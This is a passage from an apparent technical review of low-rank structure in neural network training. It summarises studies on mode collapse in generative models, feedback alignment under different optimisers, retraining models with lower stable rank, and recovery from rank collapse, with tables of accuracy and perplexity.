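Low rank can also mean that training is incomplete. *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models* (Brandon, Loureiro and colleagues, 2026) studies models that generate data by gradually moving random starting points towards a target distribution. The target has several separate clusters, or modes, and a model collapses when it fails to produce some of them. In these experiments, stable rank is the sum of the unsquared singular values divided by the largest one.

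The first model was linear and had to rotate each starting cluster onto a target cluster. Each rotation needs two directions in the weight matrix, so a matrix with too few directions can't produce every mode. The model could learn all the rotations, but from some random starts it sent two clusters to the same target. The lower the stable rank at the end of training, the more modes were missing. These collapsed solutions are stable, so further training would not recover the missing modes.

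The second kind of model used flow matching, in which a network learns the velocity that carries each point towards the target. When the modes were equally common, the linear version learned all of them. When some were more common than others, a two-layer linear version learned the most common first and the rarest last, much as Saxe and colleagues' networks learned strong patterns before weak ones. A nonlinear version learned the modes in the same order, and the stable rank of its first layer rose each time it learned another one.

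If training stops early, both kinds of model can have low rank and missing modes, but only the flow-matching model would learn the missing ones with more training. That can take a long time if the modes are rare. In the linear theory, a mode that is four times rarer takes four times as long to learn, and in the nonlinear model it took about 2.7 times as long.

### Updates with too few directions

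Low rank in the gradients can also hinder training. Boeshertz and colleagues studied feedback alignment, a method proposed as a more biologically plausible alternative to backpropagation. Backpropagation sends error signals backwards through the transposes of the forward weight matrices, whereas feedback alignment sends them through fixed random matrices. The forward weights gradually adapt to make these signals useful.

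Feedback alignment works in shallow networks but often fails in deep ones. In a network with four convolutional layers, Boeshertz and colleagues measured the effective rank of 100 gradients taken during training. It was close to the maximum of 100 with backpropagation, but stayed below 20 with feedback alignment and ended at 12, which means that successive feedback alignment steps kept pushing the weights in similar directions.

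Spreading the updates over more directions, by replacing AdamW with Muon, raised the accuracy of feedback alignment on CIFAR-10 from 58.3 to 69.8 per cent. The table shows the accuracy of AlexNet on ImageNet, where the researchers also tried batch normalisation to keep the activations from collapsing.

| Method | Feedback alignment | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.1% | 53.0% |
| AdamW with batch normalisation | 11.3% | 53.1% |
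| Muon | 11.7% | 53.2% |
| Muon with batch normalisation | 20.2% | 56.6% |

Boeshertz and colleagues ran two further tests of whether the number of directions was responsible. In one, they kept only the leading 10, 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the directions in each Muon update and rescaled the result to the same overall size. Keeping fewer directions greatly reduced accuracy with feedback alignment, especially in deeper networks, but had less effect with backpropagation.

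This is stronger evidence than a comparison of optimisers, but step size changed along with rank. Concentrating an update of fixed size in a tenth of the directions makes the step along each one 3.2 times as large. Wu and colleagues found that the strongest direction tolerates the smallest steps, so oversized steps could account for some of the lost accuracy.

In the other test, the researchers added random noise to AdamW's updates. This increased the updates' effective rank but didn't produce Muon's gains, so the extra directions have to contain information about the task to help.

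### Can a low-rank network still learn something new?

A network that has lost rank might perform well on its current task but have trouble learning the next one. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned both of their language models on text from Wikipedia, which provides a limited test of this. The table gives each model's perplexity after fine-tuning as a fraction of its perplexity before.

| | Fine-tuned with Adam | Fine-tuned with Muon |
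|---|---|---|
| Pretrained with Adam (lower stable rank) | 0.710 | 0.719 |
| Pretrained with Muon (higher stable rank) | 0.739 | 0.716 |

The model with lower stable rank improved at least as much as the other when each used its original optimiser, and changing the optimiser harmed it less. This shows that lower rank need not make a model harder to retrain, although the result covers only one new dataset and a moderately lower stable rank is far from a collapse. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) argues that features learned with Muon transfer better than those learned with Adam. It also proves, in a simplified classification model, that Muon's effective rank is higher than Adam's whenever the two have reached the same loss, so the difference in rank there is not due to one having learned more.

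Evidence from feedback alignment is also mixed. The method produces low-rank gradients and learns difficult tasks poorly, but Boeshertz and colleagues cite work by Folchini and colleagues (2025) in which it helped with continual learning, where a network learns a series of tasks.

Severe output rank collapse, by contrast, can gradually damage a model's ability to recover through further training. When Hofmann and Mäder set α back to 0.3 immediately after a collapse, seven of eight models recovered. When they waited another 500 steps or more, the 12-layer models took longer to recover, and none of the 24-layer models recovered. The models' attention patterns hardly changed during the wait, and Hofmann and Mäder did not identify what did change.

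### Telling compression from damage

The most direct way to tell damage from learning is to compare the network's loss with that of a similar network whose rank did not fall, trained on the same data for the same time. Rank alone can give a false impression of recovery. The 42 models whose rank recovered after Hofmann and Mäder restored the skip connection still had losses 0.21 to 0.56 higher than those of healthy models. The median gap of 0.44 corresponds to a perplexity about 55 per cent higher. Some of that gap may reflect the training time lost during the collapse.

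An average loss can hide damage to rare items. If a class makes up 1 per cent of the examples and its loss rises from 0.1 to 3, the overall loss rises by only 0.029. Wang and colleagues found the largest difference between Muon and Adam when they measured accuracy separately for people who appear often in the training data and people who appear rarely. For generative models, the corresponding measurement is the number of modes that appear in the output.

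If the loss is worse, training for longer can distinguish slow learning from a stable collapse. In Brandon and colleagues' flow-matching models, rank rose again as the rarer modes appeared. If the collapse persists, measuring the gradient in each block can help explain it, because an added loss term can't repair weights that its gradient doesn't reach.

Hofmann and Mäder tested that gradient measurement on a different kind of collapse. They multiplied the learning rate of eight healthy models by 16 for 200 steps. The rank collapsed within ten steps, but the query and key matrices still received a gradient, and all eight models regained their rank without treatment. But their loss ended 0.86 to 1.04 above that of models whose learning rate was not raised. The strength of the gradient did not predict which models would recover soonest (a rank correlation of −0.10). The gap in loss between each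 collapsed model and a healthy one predicted recovery time much better (a correlation of 0.79).
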